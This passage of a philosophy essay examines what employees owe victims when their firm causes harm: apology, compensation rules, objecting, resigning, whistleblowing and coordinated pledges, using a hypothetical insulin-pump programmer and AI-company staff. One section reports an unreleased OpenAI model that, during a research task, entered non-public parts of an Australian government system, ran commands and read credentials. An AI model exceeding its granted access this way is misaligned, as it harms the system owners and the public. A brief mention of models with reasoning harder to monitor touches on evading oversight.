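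An apology can give patients information and reassurance that money can't. A patient who overdosed may have spent months thinking she had miscalculated her insulin, and Ana can tell her that she hadn't. Peck and Feder, drawing on the philosopher Margaret Urban Walker, add that an apology can assure victims that they matter and are safe from further harm. Ana can't honestly assure patients that they are safe while she is preparing to release another pump with the same fault.

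Wrongdoers owe their victims more than private remorse. LeBar (2024) traces apology to our deep interest in being recognised by others. Cohen tests a similar idea by imagining a wrongdoer who writes about his guilt in a diary, which his victim later finds by accident. Cohen thinks that once each knows that the other knows, the diary has done much of what an apology does. It would have done nothing for the victim if she had never found it.

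Cohen used to hold that apologies by their nature repair, but he gave up this view after the philosopher Cindy Holder criticized it. He compares an apology to nailing a shingle to a leaky roof, which is normally a repair but can flood the house if the nail goes through a pipe. Some patients may not want to hear from Ana, and few would want 200 letters from strangers. She could send her apology through a patient's doctor and let the patient decide whether to read it.

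It is also unclear what a minor participant can apologise for. Wringe (2024), in *Who Are "We" to Apologize?*, considers a woman whose neighbours all ignore an attack on her. Each neighbour can apologise only for his own part, so she could forgive them all and still reasonably resent what they did together. Cohen doubts that anything would be left to resent. Suppose you separately hire four musicians to play at a friend's birthday, and none of them turns up. Once each has apologised, they don't owe you a further apology as a quartet.

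Cohen's example works partly because any one absence would have ruined the concert. Ana's case is different because her managers decided on the firm's behalf to hide the test result, and no apology from a programmer can cover that decision. She can still apologise for her code and her silence, but she should avoid claiming too much, since "I did this to you" would be inaccurate and would understate the managers' part.

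If Ana left before anyone tested the pump, she has no fault to admit, but it would still be appropriate for her to write that she is sorry her code hurt someone and to offer to help find the defect. Lane (2025), in *Repairing the Damage*, recalls Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a pedestrian through no fault of his own. The driver rightly feels a distress that a bystander would not, and Lane thinks he has obligations to the victim.

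### Doctors who followed the standard of care

Peck and Feder argue that doctors must apologise for carrying out unnecessary and non-consensual surgery on babies with intersex anatomies, which don't fit typical ideas of male or female. Using patients' published accounts and Claudia Card's philosophical work on evil, they reason roughly as follows:

1. The operations did intolerable harm. Patients describe scars, sterility, painful or absent sexual response, repeated humiliating examinations, and doctors who concealed what they had done.
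2. Doctors could reasonably have foreseen this harm.
3. They had no adequate excuse, since nobody had shown that the operations led to better lives.
4. A doctor who contributes to a foreseeable and inexcusable harm is to blame for his part in it, even if he followed the usual standard of care and many others did the same.
5. A person who is to blame for his part in such a harm must apologise for it.

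Premise 2 is most doubtful for the doctors who developed the treatment. In the early years, no one treated as a baby was old enough to complain. Peck and Feder accept that this may reduce those doctors' blame, but think many were at fault for not investigating the risks. This seems right, because a surgeon who never asks how his former patients are doing can't excuse himself by saying he heard no complaints. Since the mid-1990s, when patients began to speak publicly, ignorance has been a much weaker excuse.

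Konrad Blair, one of the patients, had surgery as an infant to make him look female. He learned why only after repeatedly asking for his medical records. He then asked his doctors to acknowledge that they had been wrong and to promise that things would be different for other children. They did. Peck and Feder describe this as the first such apology from a leading medical institution. Blair wrote that it restored his dignity.

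But Peck and Feder add in a note that Blair later stopped feeling positive about the apology. He thought that if it had been heartfelt, his doctors would no longer have allowed the same treatment of other children in their care. Their conduct gave him evidence about how far he could trust the promise in the letter.

The belief that good intentions are a complete defence is one obstacle to such apologies. Sean Saifa Wall confronted Terry Hensle, the surgeon who had overseen the removal of Wall's gonads in early adolescence. According to FAB Network, Hensle said that he had "no regrets" but would "absolutely" do things differently now. Peck and Feder suspect that Hensle thought he was being accused of sole responsibility. He was right to reject that accusation, but it didn't follow that he owed Wall nothing. Doctors might find it easier to apologise if patients made clear that they were asking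 them to answer only for their own part in what happened.

Other doctors blame the institution. Peck and Feder reply that institutions and standards of care have no effect unless people act. Fear of lawsuits may also explain some refusals, but not all. Another patient, Kimberly Zieselman, received an email that acknowledged only her "unsatisfactory experience". She offered to waive legal liability in return for more dialogue, and the hospital told her to get her care elsewhere.

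We can't tell from these few cases how often an apology helps. Peck and Feder, following Walker, hold that a wrongdoer must try even though success isn't guaranteed. Blair's experience suggests that trying should include working to stop the practice.

### Does a company's apology cover its staff?

Ana might hope her firm will apologise on everyone's behalf. Cohen thinks a company acts only through its members but can still apologise. In June 2024, Boeing's chief executive, David Calhoun, apologised on behalf of everyone at the company to the families of people killed in crashes of its aircraft. Cohen counts this as Boeing's own apology because the company's norms empowered Calhoun to give it.

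Cohen adds that facts about other members could prevent Boeing from counting as remorseful, such as factory workers taking bets on how many passengers would die. If so, a company's apology also requires something of its staff. Ana's colleagues could undermine the firm's apology by treating the overdoses as a joke or a nuisance.

Wringe doubts that a collective agent can apologise for its members, because the collective is distinct from them. He allows that one person can sometimes apologise for another, as a parent does for a child, most plausibly when the wrongdoer's own agency is impaired. He was discussing neighbours who organise themselves after the event, but the point seems to apply to companies too, since employees such as Boeing's engineers are adults who can speak for themselves.

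Company apologies may work differently from personal ones. Koehn (2017), in *Preliminary Thoughts on Types of Apologies*, questions the assumption that every sound apology must resemble a good apology between individuals, and Cohen, in *Corporate Apologies*, argues that an act can be an apology without all the usual features. On this view, a company might apologise well enough by telling the truth and changing its procedures, whatever its staff felt. But such an apology would not address what any particular employee did.

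OpenAI's apology to Australia is a good test. In June 2026, one of its unreleased models was looking for figures on public spending on skin medicines in the state of Victoria. According to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*, the model got into non-public parts of a government system, where it ran commands, read internal files and credentials, and saved files. The system held statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model saw patients' records.

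The Straits Times reports in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* that OpenAI learned of the breach in August but told the government only on 10 September, by emailing a publicly available address. On 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that "our response here was not good enough" and that the company was sorry.

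This was a fairly good apology by Lazare's standards. Kwon admitted both the breach and the delay, and said neither should have happened. He also promised OpenAI would notify people before it had all the facts. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, the company had already told New South Wales about a different breach within 48 hours. This gave Australians some evidence that OpenAI was changing.

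The apology was weaker on who was responsible. Kwon explained that staff had wanted more facts and had seen the breach as a technical matter, but that explanation doesn't identify who decided to wait. Sam Altman declined to appear. Kwon also agreed that the breach might never have been discovered if OpenAI hadn't sent the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI deserves credit for sending it, but this also shows how much the Australians depended on the company's own staff to speak up.

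An OpenAI payroll clerk had no part in the breach or the delay, and probably owes Australia nothing further. But if an engineer read the logs in August and agreed to wait, he should answer investigators honestly and press for faster warnings. A second public apology would add little, because Kwon has already acknowledged the delay. If the engineer had also misled his managers about how serious the breach was, Kwon's apology wouldn't cover that, because Kwon wouldn't have known about it.

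Members of an organisation probably don't need to repeat its apology if it is accurate, but a false apology may add to what they owe. Suppose Ana's firm apologises for the overdoses but says that nobody could have known about the fault. Ana then has to correct the apology, because she knows it misleads the patients again.

### Dividing a loss of $10 million

The ten injured patients have lost $1 million each. Most of this should come from the firm, and the law usually makes employers pay for harm their employees do in the course of their work. But suppose the firm is bankrupt and its insurer won't pay because the managers hid the test result. What Ana should pay then depends on which rule we use:

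| Rule | Ana pays | Each patient gets from her |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional liability, if her share is 1% | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| Joint and several liability | Up to $10 million | Up to $1 million |
| Giving up gains | $20,000 | $2,000 |

Under **proportional liability**, each participant pays for her own share of the wrong. This is attractive because Ana chose her own actions but not her managers'. It also gives her a definite sum to pay, after which she can get on with her life.

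Its weakest point is that the patients bear the loss when other participants can't or won't pay. If only Ana and nine colleagues with equal shares have any money, the patients receive just $1 million of the $10 million they are owed. It is also hard to say what the 1% is based on. The injuries required faulty code, a decision to hide the result, and someone to sell the pumps. If any one of these had been missing, no patient would have overdosed, so we can't divide the compensation by causation alone.

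Under **joint and several liability**, the patients can recover the whole loss from any participant, who may then try to make the others pay their shares. The argument for this rule is that when one wrongdoer cannot pay, it is fairer for another wrongdoer to bear the loss than for a victim to bear it.

In *Reparative Justice*, Kelly considers the objection that people should pay only in proportion to their own contributions. She replies that people who coordinate their actions can be held responsible for what they did together. She contrasts them with the last driver to cross the I-35W bridge in Minneapolis before it collapsed. He may have weakened the bridge to breaking point, but he shared no project with the other drivers, so he owes nothing for the collapse.

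This explains why Ana can't ignore the other 99%. It doesn't show that she must pay all of it, and Kelly allows that members may be responsible to different degrees. The weakest point of joint and several liability is that the amount Ana has to pay depends on her colleagues' finances. If her managers have spent everything, she could owe $10 million for 1% of the wrong. She would go bankrupt, and the patients still wouldn't get most of the money.

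A compromise is to make the managers who hid the result liable for the whole sum, and to ask Ana for her own share plus part of any shortfall, up to what she can reasonably afford. Some American states do something similar by keeping joint liability for people who acted intentionally or were mostly at fault. Ana's extra payment would still be somewhat arbitrary, but less arbitrary than leaving nearly the whole loss with patients who did nothing wrong.

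**Giving up gains** requires Ana to hand over her $20,000 bonus. Someone who innocently buys a stolen bicycle should give it back, and keeping a bonus that came from hidden overdoses seems wrong for a similar reason. This argument doesn't require measuring Ana's contribution or her guilt.

The weakest point of requiring people to give up their gains is that gains may have little to do with losses. Even if all 200 employees had each received and returned $20,000, the patients would get $4 million and remain $6 million short. Employees may also have earned part of their bonuses honestly. If Ana would have received $12,000 for work on a safe pump, only the other $8,000 came from the wrong. And if she owes only what she still has, a colleague who spent his bonus on a holiday owes nothing, which is unfair to people who save.

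A wrongdoer may also owe any growth in the gains. Lane imagines murdering his rich brother, inheriting his money and skilfully tripling it. He could not plausibly claim to have earned the increase. If Ana bought shares with her bonus and they are now worth $60,000, she should probably hand over the full $60,000, though her case is much less serious.

The gains a participant gives up can count toward the compensation she owes. If Ana gives the patients her $20,000 bonus, she still owes $80,000 of her $100,000 share of the damage. Giving up gains matters most as a minimum, because it applies even when her share of the damage is smaller than what she received.

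Whichever rule we choose, a participant shouldn't pay with somebody else's money. Lane describes a woman whose young son breaks things in a shop. She admits she owes the shopkeeper $100, then takes it from her sister's purse. Ana's firm would do much the same if it compensated the injured patients by raising the price of insulin for other diabetics.

### When nobody has been hurt yet

Now suppose the firm has sold all 100,000 pumps, but nobody has overdosed yet. Each patient faces a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $1 million, which is an average loss of $100. If the firm paid every patient $100, it would spend $10 million, the same as it would cost to compensate the ten people who will later be injured.

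But the ten injured patients would then each have only $100 toward a loss of $1 million. If the firm paid for both the exposure and the injuries, it would pay $20 million for $10 million of damage. A $10 million fund that pays whoever is hurt would be better. Paying for exposure makes more sense if patients can use the money to insure themselves, which they can't do if the fault is secret.

Exposing someone to a risk sometimes wrongs them even if nothing happens. If a man secretly points a revolver with one bullet in it at his sleeping neighbour and pulls the trigger, he has wronged her even if the chamber is empty and she never finds out. If she did find out, she could reasonably demand an apology and call the police. It is harder to say what loss money would make up for.

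The firm wronged all 100,000 of Ana's patients, including the 99,990 or so who will never overdose, because it hid the 1 in 10,000 risk and they never got to decide whether it was acceptable. It owes every one of them the truth, and it may also owe a refund to those who wouldn't have bought the pump if they had known. This doesn't mean that every risk wrongs somebody. Drivers don't owe a few pence to each pedestrian they pass, because pedestrians know about cars, often benefit from them, and have some say over the rules of the road.

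Patients who learn that the fault exposed them may also lose sleep or pay for extra check-ups, and they can reasonably ask the firm to cover the bills. Some American courts have ordered polluters to pay for medical monitoring of people who had not yet fallen ill. OpenAI's apology to Australia similarly didn't depend on anyone having misused a patient's records.

Compensation doesn't work for the largest risks. Suppose an AI system had a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people. The expected loss would be 8 million lives, or $8 trillion at the pump example's figure of $1 million per life. No company could pay that, and if the disaster happened, nobody would be left to compensate.

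### Reducing the danger

Before anyone is hurt, a participant can make injuries less likely, which is better than compensating for them later. Suppose the firm has sold 40,000 pumps, which will injure about four people. Ana spends a few weekends writing a patch that removes 90% of the danger, preventing 3.6 injuries and $3.6 million in losses. The patch could do patients 90 times as much good as the $40,000 she would otherwise owe in compensation, which is her 1% share of the loss from four injuries.

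Lane argues that repair must clearly relate to the damage. A university couldn't make up for racial discrimination by giving its victims a lifetime's supply of Coke Zero, however much they enjoyed it. Ana could warn patients, write a patch, pay for replacement pumps or fund an independent laboratory to test them, but a donation to the opera wouldn't count as repair, even if many of the patients like opera.

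This test is useful for judging safety research by someone who helped build a dangerous AI system. Suppose Mei, whose chatbot gives bad medical advice to about five users a day, joins a safety team. If she develops a filter that catches the bad advice, she is repairing the damage, as Ana would with a patch. Research on controlling much more powerful systems would not help those users. But if Mei had also helped speed up AI in general, that research would relate to the danger this created.

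The research also has to reduce the risk overall. Suppose each release of a new system carries a 1% chance of disaster, and Mei's work cuts this to 0.8%. If her company responds by making two releases in the time it would have made one, the total risk rises to about 1.6%, even though each system is safer. She can't know in advance whether this will happen, but she should at least find out how the company plans to use her results.

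Some safety work is what a developer already owed. A firm that starts testing its pumps properly, for example, hasn't made up for the ones it failed to test. Information Age reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, and is spending over $500,000 a day to review old records for misbehaviour. Looking for past breaches and telling the people affected is repair. The extra monitoring that Kwon promised for new models is mostly ordinary care, though it also makes the apology more believable.

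Mei's salary doesn't stop her research from being repair, because the users benefit whether or not she is paid. But a well-paid job requires very little sacrifice from her and doesn't involve giving up any gains. And if she fixes the chatbot but never mentions the hidden test, the people who followed its advice still won't know why they fell ill.

Ana may also fail, as Evan Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for safe superintelligence suggests. Sincere effort surely counts for something. But if her patch doesn't work, she must tell the patients, or they will rely on it.

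### Equity, donations and resignation

Employees who leave AI companies sometimes give up a lot of money, but this is not always the same as giving up gains from a wrong. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested. He said he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", which makes him a more credible critic of the AI race.

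It worked less well as a way of giving up gains. Coxon never received the equity, so Anthropic kept it when he left, and the people he thinks the company endangers got nothing. Ana would have the same problem if she refused her bonus, because the firm would keep the $20,000.

Coxon still has equity in OpenAI, which he also accuses of gambling with people's lives. If his work there was wrong, that equity is the gain he should give up, ideally to people reducing the danger. His criticism may be sincere even if he keeps it, since he stands to lose money if people believe him and OpenAI's value falls. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. His complaint was about the race and what it might lead to, so anyone who thinks the race is justified will deny that he has anything to repay.

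Daniel Kokotajlo risked his OpenAI equity to stay free to criticise the company. If he had lost the equity, it would have gone back to OpenAI, so the loss would have been a cost of disclosure rather than a form of compensation.

Other employees keep their equity and promise to give much of it away. Suppose Mei has $2 million of shares and pledges half to a malaria charity that saves a life for every $5,000. Her gift would save 200 people, which may well be better than anything she could do for her chatbot's victims. But she can't tell an injured user that helping somebody else settles what she owes him. By Lane's test, she would come closer to repair by paying for injured users' medical treatment or funding independent testing of chatbots.

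A pledge can also make it harder to judge the work itself. The higher the share price, the more Mei can give, so she has a respectable reason to want her company to grow and to stay until her next shares vest. She could reduce this problem by giving away shares as soon as she can, rather than promising money she doesn't yet have, which may never benefit anybody.

Lane suggests that resigning can be a form of repair. He assumes that systemic racism has kept members of ethnic minorities out of university posts and that universities should appoint more of them. If universities do this only through hiring preferences, the whole burden falls on white applicants rather than on white staff who already have jobs. He therefore tentatively suggests that some existing staff should resign to make room, which he calls **conscientious resignation**.

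Lane admits that his proposal has practical problems. The families of those who resign would lose income, universities might abolish the posts to save money, and it is unclear which staff should go. But if a university fills a vacancy with someone from a group it has excluded, the resignation gives that group something racism denied it.

Most resignations from AI companies don't work like this. The people at risk don't want Coxon's job, and Anthropic can give it to someone who will do the same research. Indulge Express' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reports that Coxon accepted that resigning wouldn't slow the race on its own. He presented it as adding an insider's voice to the warnings, so any repair would come from what he said and what others did about it.

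Resigning can help repair the damage if the person's presence is part of it. The head of testing at Ana's firm hid the overdose result, so patients have little reason to believe anything he signs, and the firm now needs them to believe what it tells them about the recall. If he hands his records to an independent tester and steps down, his departure will make the new results easier for patients to trust.

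## Order, cost and coordination among the duties

Ana may owe her patients an objection, a resignation, a warning and money, and meeting one of these duties can make another harder to meet. Many people would tell her to object first, then leave, and then go public.

### Object, leave, go public

The best reason for Ana to object first is that her managers may have made a mistake. Suppose the head of engineering misread the test report and thought the fault affected 1 user in 10 million. An email could correct him within a day, without Ana accusing anyone in public. If the firm sells 5,000 pumps a month, waiting two weeks for his answer would lead to about a quarter of an injury on average, while a careless newspaper story could hurt about four patients.

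The rule also puts smaller breaches of trust before larger ones. Ana breaks no promise by writing a memo, or by resigning if she works her notice, but she may break her confidentiality agreement by disclosing. Under De George's theory, an employee should similarly try internal procedures before going outside the organization.

It is less obvious why leaving should come before going public. Patients need the warning more than they need Ana's resignation, though some people think it dishonourable to denounce a firm while taking its money. In September 2026, a month before he resigned from Google DeepMind, Andreas Kirsch spoke out, writing that he was "worried that AI will kill us all", as The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports.

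The rule fails when there is no time to follow it. Suppose Ana learns on Friday evening that an update going out on Saturday morning will raise the risk of injury from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 for the 40,000 people already using the pump. About 400 of them would be injured. She should still email her managers, because they can cancel the update faster than anyone else, but she shouldn't wait for a reply before ringing the regulator.

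Objecting first also fails when it would alert people who will hide the evidence. If the only copy of the test report is on a server that the head of testing controls, and Ana tells him the report worries her, he may delete it. She would do better to ask a lawyer how she can lawfully preserve it, and object afterwards.

Objecting internally can also expose Ana if she later reports outside the firm. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, calls it a classic mistake to complain internally and then blow the whistle, because the company can guess that the same person did both. He says companies also check how often each employee opened a leaked document, and he recommends talking first to Psst, a non-profit that gives tech workers legal advice. But if everyone kept quiet to stay anonymous, managers who had made an honest mistake would first hear about it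 from the regulator. Ana could instead get four colleagues to sign her memo, so that the firm can't easily tell which of the five blew the whistle.

Finally, if Ana leaves too early, she can lose access to information she needs to disclose. If she resigns on Monday and the firm closes her account, she won't see the new test results due on Thursday, which might confirm the fault or show that somebody has fixed it. That is a good reason to stay until Thursday, but not until next year in case something worse turns up. The officials who doubted the Vietnam War persuaded themselves to stay by reasoning in that second way.

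So asking which later steps each step would rule out is more useful than following a fixed order. Ana should usually begin with the step that leaves her the most options, unless the delay would harm patients. In most cases this still means objecting first.

### Where the duties conflict

| If Ana... | This becomes easier | This becomes harder |
|---|---|---|
| objects inside the firm | Showing later that she gave it a chance | Disclosing anonymously |
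| resigns | Criticising the firm in public | Objecting from inside, seeing documents, paying compensation |
| tells outsiders | Getting the pumps recalled | Keeping her job and her colleagues' trust |
| compensates patients | Apologising credibly | Affording to resign |

Suppose three colleagues are helping Ana write a patch, and she goes to the regulator without telling them. They may wonder what she has said about them and stop helping. A confidential report would probably damage their trust in her less than a newspaper story would. Telling them beforehand would damage it even less, provided none of them warns the managers.

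The duty to compensate patients seems to give Ana a reason to keep her job. Suppose the firm has sold 40,000 pumps, so her 1% share of the losses is $40,000. She can save $2,000 a month on her present salary, but only $500 in the job she would move to. Paying the patients would take her 20 months if she stays and almost seven years if she leaves.

But the firm is still selling 5,000 pumps a month. These add $500,000 to the patients' losses and $5,000 to her share, so her debt grows by $3,000 a month even if she hands over everything she saves. It would grow faster if she left, because the new pumps would still run her code. She can't catch up until the sales end, so she should try to get them stopped before she worries about her savings.

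### How much must a participant give up?

To work out how much cost a duty can require someone to bear, philosophers often use the example of a passer-by who sees a child drowning. In *The Implications of Failing to Assist*, Barry and Øverland (2014) assume that if he just happens to be there, he must accept a moderate cost to save her, perhaps even a broken limb, but not the loss of his home or retirement savings. If he pushed her in, deliberately or carelessly, he must accept much more, and other people may force him to.

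Ana is closer to the man who pushed the child, although she meant no harm when she wrote the code. Suppose going to the regulator would cost her $60,000 in lost pay and has only a 1% chance of preventing the six injuries still to come. If each injury is valued at $1 million, the expected benefit is also $60,000. A stranger could reasonably refuse to pay that much, but Ana has less justification for refusing because she would be leaving patients with a danger she helped create.

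A bystander's duty can also grow if he ignores it. Suppose Bill must bear up to 10 units of cost to save a child in a river, and could save her by throwing a float at a cost of 1. He does nothing, the river carries her into rough water, and saving her would now cost 15. Barry and Øverland think he may now have to bear the 15, because her greater danger is partly his fault. One simple formula subtracts the cost of throwing the float from the original 10 and adds the remaining 9 to his limit, making 19. They find this too crude, because it adds nothing if the first rescue would have cost the full 10, and seems to add too little if he could have saved her just by pressing a button.

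The accountant at Ana's firm could end up in Bill's position. When he first read the test report, he could have sent it to the regulator anonymously. A year later, the firm has deleted its copies and the regulator needs him to testify under his own name. He can hardly object that this is more than a bystander owes, since his delay made it necessary. Barry and Øverland would make some allowance for someone who had tried to help and failed, so he would owe less if he had at least sent a memo.

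The same sacrifice can also be much harder for one person than another. Suppose the firm dismisses three people for the same disclosure:

- Ana has a year's savings and finds work in four months.
- Dev is in the United States on an H-1B visa, which depends on his employer, and he usually has 60 days to find another sponsor, change his status or leave the country.
- Carl supports two children and relies on the firm's health insurance for their treatment.

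Carl's children had no part in the pump, so he would be making them suffer for something they didn't do. That is a strong reason not to expect him to give up their treatment, but a weak one for a parent earning $400,000 to let patients overdose so that he can keep paying for a private school.

A person's visa or dependants more often change what they should do than remove the duty altogether. Dev could confirm the facts to the regulator in confidence, while Ana puts her name to them. People who can see trouble coming should also prepare for it. The political philosopher David Miller suggests in *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue* that we may owe it to others not to make ourselves incapable of ever rescuing anyone. An engineer who spends every bonus before it arrives does something similar, because they can never afford to resign.

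### Doing other people's share

Suppose the patch needs five weekends of work, and Ana and four other engineers could each do one. If the other four go skiing instead, must Ana work all five weekends?

In *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue*, Miller imagines five people on a beach, each of whom ought to save one of five drowning swimmers. If four of them turn away, he thinks the fifth has done what justice demands once he has saved one swimmer. He has a strong reason to save the other swimmers, and perhaps a humanitarian duty, but they can't complain that he wronged them if he doesn't. Miller compares him to someone who borrows a car with a friend and damages it. If the friend refuses to pay his half of the repair, the first person doesn't owe the whole bill.

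A blog post, *fair shares and others responsibilities* (2008), replies to the philosopher Liam Murphy's similar view. It may be wrong for Ana to suffer because her colleagues are selfish, but it is also wrong for the patients to, and they would suffer much more. *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping* (Finley 2023) agrees that people who do their part must take up at least some of the slack, and blames the unfairness on those who shirk. By going skiing, Ana's colleagues wrong both the patients and her.

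Finley also considers an excuse that shirkers might give. Six children are drowning, and three people could each save two easily or three at most. One of them saves three while Smith and Jones watch. Jones says he didn't add to the rescuer's burden, because Smith wasn't going to help and she would have had to save three anyway. Smith says the same about Jones. The Dresden crews' excuse has the same form. Finley replies that Smith and Jones each contributed to her burden, just as each person who votes for the winner contributes to the victory without casting the deciding vote.

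Ana's case differs from Miller's beach case because she can't pick out one-fifth of the patients to save. Her code is involved in every overdose, and a fifth of a patch protects nobody, so she would waste her first weekend if she stopped there. Five weekends of work is a modest sacrifice to prevent 3.6 injuries, so she should probably do it all and then ask her colleagues to compensate her. Miller would support that request, since he thinks someone who does a lazy lifeguard's job can demand compensation.

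### A threshold for leaving

Although Ana can write her colleagues' share of a patch, she can't resign for them. One resignation would hardly disrupt her firm, but 100 would, so each employee may reasonably want to know who else is leaving.

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, gave each person a threshold, meaning the number of others who must act before that person does. His main example was a riot, but the same reasoning applies to resignations. Suppose a company has 100 employees. One will leave even if nobody else does, one will leave after one other has left, one after two have left, and so on up to one who will leave only after the other 99 have. The first resignation prompts the second, those two prompt the third, and so on until all 100 have left.

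If the employee who would have left after 1 departure instead waits for 2, the first employee still resigns, but nobody is willing to be second, so the other 99 stay. Yet the average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51.

Let *F(L)* be the number of employees whose threshold is *L* or lower. If *L* people have left, the total will rise to *F(L)*, so departures continue while *F(L)* is greater than *L* and stop when the two are equal:

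| People who have left, *L* | *F(L)* in the first company | *F(L)* in the second company |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |

In the second company, three people would leave if two had gone, but the total never gets past one.

Granovetter concluded that it is risky to infer what individuals want from what their group does. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, give a starker example, in which everyone is eager to act but needs just one other person to go first, so nobody acts.

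Macy and Evtushenko also found that outcomes are less fragile when people are slightly unpredictable. Someone who would normally wait for two departures might resign after one because she has had a bad week. In one version of their model, she has about a 45% chance of doing so. The second company has two such people, so there is about a 70% chance that at least one of them resigns, which may restart the departures. But people in this model can change their minds and drop out, so it describes strikes better than resignations.

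Granovetter expected untenured teachers to wait for more colleagues to strike before joining than tenured teachers would, because untenured teachers have more to lose. Dev might likewise wait for 50 colleagues to leave, while Ana would wait for only two. People with savings therefore have a further reason to leave first, since each departure makes leaving safer for the others.

Something similar may have happened in September 2026, although people spoke out rather than left. The Irish Times reported that after Jacob Coxon resigned, an Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying". Staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind then published their own fears. But Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate* reports that William Saunders had told a US Senate committee in 2024 that he left OpenAI because he had lost faith in its decisions, and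 his testimony had much less effect. The attack on Hugging Face two months before Coxon left may already have made many people more willing to speak.

### Conditional pledges

In a conditional pledge, each employee promises to leave only if a certain number of people sign. In the company where departures stopped at one, three signatures would be enough. The person with a threshold of 0 and the two with a threshold of 2 could sign, because each would leave with two others. After they left, the person who needed three departures would follow, and then the remaining 96.

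People who sign a joint letter or pledge need to know that the other names are real. The organisers of the 2026 letter on military AI, "We Will Not Be Divided", made Google and OpenAI staff prove that they had a company email address, according to Clubic's *Des centaines d'ingénieurs chez Google et OpenAI s'unissent pour bloquer l'utilisation militaire* (2026). The signers of a pledge to resign would also want the organisers to keep their names secret until enough people had joined. Some people will promise to resign and then back out because they need the salary. The signers could reduce that risk by giving signed resignation letters to a lawyer, who would send them all on the same day.

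Staff at rival companies could also coordinate through a pledge. Alexander imagines in Astral Codex Ten that OpenAI's managers want a model whose reasoning is harder to monitor, because they expect Anthropic to build one if OpenAI doesn't. OpenAI's staff could refuse, and ask Anthropic's staff to promise to strike if their company built one. He admits that this may be borderline legal, partly because the demand has little to do with working conditions.

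Executives have much the same problem as the employees who are each waiting for one other person to act. According to the Irish Times, Sam Altman told staff in September that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. If two companies each wait for the other, neither slows down. Both OpenAI and Anthropic fear that an agreement to slow down together could break competition law.

A conditional pledge is a poor answer to someone who says that Ana must stop contributing to a serious wrong. The courier whose parcels contain poison may not keep delivering them until 59 other couriers agree to stop. The pledge makes more sense for someone who thinks Ana's work is permissible unless a joint departure would prevent the harm. Two bloggers who both take the danger of AI seriously disagree partly over this issue. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, rejects the view that worried employees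 must quit whatever their role and whatever rival companies do. He wants a global pause or, failing that, a pause agreed among the leading companies. thezvi, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs "a damn good reason" to continue.

### The threat to leave OpenAI

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. By the end of Monday, 747 of its 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) quotes their terms, which required the directors to appoint two new independent directors, reinstate Altman and former president Greg Brockman, and then all resign. Altman returned to OpenAI within days.

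Conditions for a joint threat were close to ideal. Microsoft had promised jobs for everyone, so the staff would have risked fairly little by leaving, whereas OpenAI could not have survived losing 97% of them. Signing was less risky still, because the signers wrote only that they "may choose to resign", as quoted by The Guardian. They did add that they would do so "imminently" if the board refused.

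We can't tell from the total how many signers felt strongly. Once 700 colleagues have signed, a doubter may sign to avoid standing out. Ilya Sutskever signed too, although he was a director and had reportedly coordinated the move against Altman. He said he regretted his part in it.

According to InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*, the signers accused the directors of lacking competence, judgement and care for the company's mission and employees. None of the quoted demands concerned safety, though some signers may have believed that a better board would make OpenAI safer. But the board's power to dismiss the chief executive was an important check on him, and the staff overrode it. A later board with good reason to dismiss him would have to consider whether the staff would override it again.

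Andrew Trask's figures for the July 2026 petition imply that OpenAI now has more than 10,000 employees, so a threat by 97% of them would need about 10,000 signatures. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that a dozen top researchers would be enough to make an AI company negotiate. They could use that power to demand independent evaluators or larger bonuses.

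## Which duties fall on staff of AI developers

The case for saying that staff of AI developers have remedial duties is:

1. The company imposes a grave risk on other people without adequate justification.
2. The employee knowingly contributes to this.
3. Anyone who knowingly contributes to such a wrong acquires remedial duties.
4. So the employee has remedial duties.

The same argument is hard to reject when applied to Ana's firm, because nobody could justify hiding the overdose fault. With AI, people disagree mostly about premise 1. The conclusion is also weaker than it may look, since an employee could accept it and still think she owes an honest memo but not her resignation.

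### Is the gamble justified?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives some of the best support for premise 1 in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, an essay he published in November 2025 before starting a job helping to design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He thinks AI has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone alive. He also thinks its medical and economic benefits do not currently justify the danger.

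A rough calculation supports him. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, or 6 million a year. A 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people means 80 million deaths on average, so removing one percentage point of risk would justify delaying the technology by up to 13 years. But if the whole risk is only one in a million, it means 8,000 deaths on average, and removing it would justify a delay of about half a day.

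A great deal therefore depends on the size of the risk, which nobody knows how to measure. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) contrasts Dario Amodei, who put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10–25%, with the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants to develop AI faster and without limits. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers that Nolan cites, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe, which is high enough to make premise 1 a serious claim.

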